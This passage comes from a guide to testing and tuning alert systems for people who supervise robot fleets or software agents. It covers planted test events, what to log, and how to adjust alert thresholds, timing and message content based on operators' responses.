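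2. **Planted rare events.** Stop a simulated robot at an unpredictable time, once or twice a session. Some of these events should trigger no alert, to test whether anyone notices. Include false alarms at the rate expected in real use, which may be five for every true one.
3. **A sudden burst.** Cut the network for all twenty robots at once, and have one robot report an unrelated problem, such as a person trapped against it, just before the cut. Record whether the operator finds that message among the others.
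4. **A failed sensor or lost link.** Freeze one robot's camera picture while its heartbeat continues, then cut another robot's link completely. Record how long the operator goes on treating the old information as current.
5. **A long quiet period.** Let nothing happen for an hour or more, then plant a problem that requires remote control. The time of the problem should vary, so that operators can't learn that something always happens at the end.
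6. **A repeat after weeks of use.** Plant new events of the same difficulty. Compare misses and response times with the first test, and check which alerts people have muted.

The same plan works for a software agent. The planted event might be a wrong date in the third invoice. The burst might be five agents asking for approval at the same time, and the lost link might be a website that stops responding while the progress bar stays at 60 percent.

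### What to log and what to change

Once the policy is in use, the software should record for every event:

- when it began and when the system detected it;
- when the message went out, or why the system held it back;
- when the person opened the message, and what they were doing at the time;
- what they did about it, when, and whether it was necessary.

It should also record when people check the status display without a message prompting them, and staff should add problems they learned about in other ways, such as from a customer's complaint.

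| Pattern in the log | What to change |
|---|---|
| People dismiss most alerts of one type, and nothing goes wrong | **Threshold:** make it stricter, or add a short delay |
| Complaints reveal problems that triggered no alert | **Threshold:** make it more sensitive, or find a better signal |
| People open messages late but then act quickly | **Timing:** hold routine messages for a break, and make urgent ones more prominent |
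| Many problems solve themselves before anyone opens the message | **Timing:** wait longer, and delete messages that are no longer true |
| People open messages at once but search the camera or log before acting | **Content:** put the missing fact in the message |
| People act quickly but do the wrong thing | **Content:** state the cause and the decision more clearly |
| People keep checking the display when there is no message | **Content:** show how old the information is, or add a regular summary |

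Changing one setting at a time lets the designer tell which change helped. A small rise in misses may be due to chance. If a fleet averages two misses a month, about one month in seven will have four or more even when nothing has changed. The designer should therefore decide in advance how large a rise calls for a new threshold, but investigate every serious miss, such as a robot left standing in traffic, as soon as it happens.
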